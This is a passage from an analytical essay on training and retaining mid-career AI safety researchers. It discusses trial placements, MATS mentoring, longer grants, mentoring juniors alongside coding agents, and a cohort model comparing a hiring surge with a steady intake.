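The two ideas conflict because they need the same supervisors but test different things. In four weeks, an employer can see whether someone learns quickly, communicates well and fits the team. But a research project may not fail until its third month, and the employer most needs to know how the candidate responds when that happens. Four-week trials also produce little research. Only three fit in the time of a twelve-week fellowship, so the higher estimate presumably also assumes that trials are easier to run or that each supervisor takes more people.

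An employer could use a short trial to choose candidates for a longer placement. If supervision takes one day a week per person, giving 12 candidates a six-month placement would use 312 days of supervisors' time. Giving all 12 a four-week trial and the best three a further six months would use 126, but the employer would lose anyone who starts slowly and becomes excellent later. Trials also suit recent fellows better than experienced entrants, who often have a job to leave.

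MATS already works somewhat like this. Halfway through the programme, fellows submit a research plan that explains which risk they want to reduce and how their project would help. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS decides who gets an extension mainly from this plan and the mentor's feedback. He called the plan a first attempt at testing whether people can justify their research. The host, who works on another fellowship, said he had met one or two MATS alumni with strong technical skills who were weak at forming hypotheses and analysing results. One or two cases are weak evidence, but a longer placement should reveal gaps of this kind.

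There may be more mentors for longer placements than the shortage suggests. Kidd said that 275 people applied to mentor in MATS's summer programme and that it rejected about 80%. He thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passes such names to other programmes. Mentoring a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than employing a junior for three years, so these applicants don't end the shortage. But some of them could supervise a second placement for fellows who have already shown promise, which would probably help the mid-career group more than admitting another hundred beginners.

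### Evaluations, codebases and government placements

MATS also proposes that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take an hour or two per fellow and could influence the next hiring round. If mentors were unwilling to give low marks, employers would soon ignore the evaluations, as they already ignore academic references. MATS could ask mentors to compare each fellow with previous ones, then check after two years whether the fellows rated as independent were running projects. It could also publish how generous each mentor's ratings tend to be.

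Like a stronger CV, though, an evaluation doesn't make anyone more skilled, and it may only change which fellow gets a job.

Fellows usually write small programs that only they use, while engineers at AI companies change software that hundreds of others depend on. MATS's interviewees suggested a shared computing cluster and codebase where fellows could learn this skill by submitting changes for others to review. The codebase would need permanent engineers to maintain it. More advanced fellows could do some of the reviewing, which would give them early practice at judging other people's work.

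It would be less useful as a route into AI companies' product safety teams, which hire mostly from within. Non-profits that build tools for many users might benefit more.

For governance, the interviewees preferred placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks over having them do policy projects on their own. Officials would do much of the teaching, so these placements would need little supervision from the AI safety field. However, the placements would depend on offices that have other priorities and may have to restrict access by nationality.

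### Keeping people for long enough

Better retention may be the cheapest way to enlarge the mid-career group. In the cohort model, 10% of people leave each year and the mid-career group settles at 299. If only 5% left, 86 of every 100 recruits would reach mid-career instead of 73, and the group would settle at 388, 30% more. The number of juniors would rise by only 5%, from 271 to 285, whereas reaching 388 through hiring would require about 352 juniors at a time. The full benefit of better retention would take around seven years to appear, although some of it would appear in the first year.

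Halving the number of people who leave may not be realistic, and nobody knows whether AI safety loses 10% of its people a year. Some people also leave because the work doesn't suit them, and keeping them would help nobody.

Lengthening grants is an obvious place to start. A junior researcher needs about three years of supervised work, so one on one-year grants has to win two renewals. If each renewal has an 85% chance, 28% of these researchers lose their funding before they finish training. Small organisations have a similar problem. According to Kidd, non-profit funders often give a new organisation three to six months of money at first, which isn't long enough to promise anyone a career.

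Funders have a good reason to keep grants short, since short grants let them stop paying for work that goes badly. A rolling grant would be a compromise. The funder would decide each year whether to add another year, so researchers would always have at least 12 months' notice before their money ended. Employers could do the same with fixed-term posts. This would add almost no work for supervisors, but the funder would sometimes pay for a year of work it no longer wanted.

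Promoting researchers without making them line managers, as Google DeepMind does, could retain those who would be unhappy as managers. But it could worsen the field's shortage of supervisors if the best researchers used this route to avoid working with juniors altogether. An employer could prevent this by making teaching part of every senior job. For example, a senior researcher with no direct reports might spend half a day a week going through juniors' experiments with them.

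Employers could also use contracts that commit graduates to several years with the firm that trains them. One software engineer has suggested this, though he expects that such contracts would lower pay and productivity. As an alternative, he suggests a levy on all employers, refunded to those that train juniors, like the British apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of payroll. Binding contracts seem poorly suited to AI safety, where someone may do more good by moving to another organisation. Funders could imitate the levy by paying an employer a bonus when one of its juniors begins to run projects, whether or not that person stays.

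### Learning with AI

Agents can give juniors more experiments to learn from, and a routine might stop juniors from accepting the results uncritically. Before an agent runs an experiment, the junior writes down the expected result and what would count against the hypothesis. Afterwards, the junior checks part of the data by hand and explains any surprise to a colleague without using AI. A supervisor could read one page of these notes a week to see where the junior's reasoning goes wrong.

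This fits Shen and Tamkin's results, but their short coding experiment doesn't show that such a routine would develop research taste. The routine would also slow juniors down, and a supervisor with a deadline will be tempted to drop it.

In Russinovich and Hanselman's plan for software companies, juniors and their mentors would direct coding agents together. The junior would see why the mentor rejects a plausible fix, which the finished code doesn't show. If AI safety hired juniors for all of the roughly 370 openings estimated earlier, it would need 74 to 123 mentors at the plan's ratio of three to five juniors per mentor, in a field of perhaps 1,100 people. At one day a week per junior, a mentor with three juniors would spend 60% of the week teaching, and a mentor with five would spend all of it.

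An employer that adopts this plan has to treat mentoring as a job and judge mentors partly by how their juniors develop. 80,000 Hours found that many staff at AI safety organisations are too busy with urgent work to do more training, although some organisations now run reading groups and internal mentoring. Telling those staff to teach more will achieve little unless they have less other work.

### Recovering from a hiring halt

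An employer that has to cut hiring should try not to cut it to zero. In the cohort model, replacing the two-year halt with hiring of 30 people a year would leave 202 mid-career researchers in year four rather than 160. A small intake also keeps supervisors in practice and students aware of the field, which the American weapons laboratories found hard to do after their own halt.

People who can teach are worth keeping longest. A core team of two or three supervisors and a few juniors could preserve an organisation's methods and its reasons for choosing problems. The team needs real projects, as the submarine builders found, so a funder would have to pay for research as well as salaries.

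Former staff can return to the work faster than new people can learn it. An organisation could keep in touch with people who leave, pay some of them to review research for a few hours a month, and offer part-time posts to those with families or other jobs. Someone who has been away for two years would have to catch up on new models and methods, but would probably still know how to design an experiment. Rehiring them adds to the field only if they had left it, rather than moved to another organisation within it.

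Experienced people from other fields could fill more of the gap if AI safety were easier to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made. Two Generator residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, are running a free three-day workshop for experienced people considering the move. Three days is enough to meet employers and decide whether to go further. Those who want to become researchers would then need a paid placement of perhaps six to twelve months with a named supervisor, and the field should admit only as many as it can supervise.

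### A surge or a steady intake

When funding returns, employers may want to make up for the missed hiring by taking on many juniors at once. Suppose a long halt has left a field with no juniors but with enough supervisors for 271 at a time, the normal number in the cohort model. The field plans to hire 600 people, either 100 a year for six years, or 300 a year for two years and then nobody for four. As before, 10% leave each year, and a junior needs the equivalent of three fully supervised years.

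In the second year of the surge, there are 570 juniors but only enough supervision for 271. Supervisors could divide their time equally, so that everyone learns more slowly, or supervise 271 people properly, so that the rest get no help and leave. The table counts everyone who has reached mid-career by each year, including those who later leave.

| Year | Steady intake | Surge, supervision shared equally | Surge, unsupervised juniors leave |
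|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 198 |
| 4 | 146 | 0 | 217 |
| 5 | 219 | 177 | 217 |
| 6 | 292 | 354 | 217 |
| 7 | 365 | 354 | 217 |
| 8 | 437 | 354 | 217 |

The steady intake trains the most people in the end. If supervisors in the surge divide their time among all the juniors, the juniors take about five years to reach mid-career instead of three, and more of them leave before then. If supervisors take no more than 271 juniors, the surge produces its first mid-career researchers quickly because it fills every place at once, but it wastes about 300 of the 600 recruits.

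The early lead suggests that a field with idle supervisors should start with a somewhat larger intake. It could hire 140 people in each of the first two years without exceeding the limit, but it would then have room for only about 30 in the third year, which would create a small missing cohort. The steady plan also has an advantage not shown in the table, because its first recruits can supervise others from year three, while a surge with shared supervision produces no new supervisors until year five.

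All this depends on how badly learning suffers when supervisors are overloaded. In Bloesch and Weber's data on open-source software, the effect was mild. If research were similar, about 360 people would reach mid-career by year four under the surge, compared with 146 under the steady intake. Someone who expects AI to take over most research in the early 2030s would then have good reason to prefer the surge, even though it trains fewer people overall. Larger employers could measure this effect in research by giving some supervisors two juniors and others four, then recording how long each junior takes to run a project alone.
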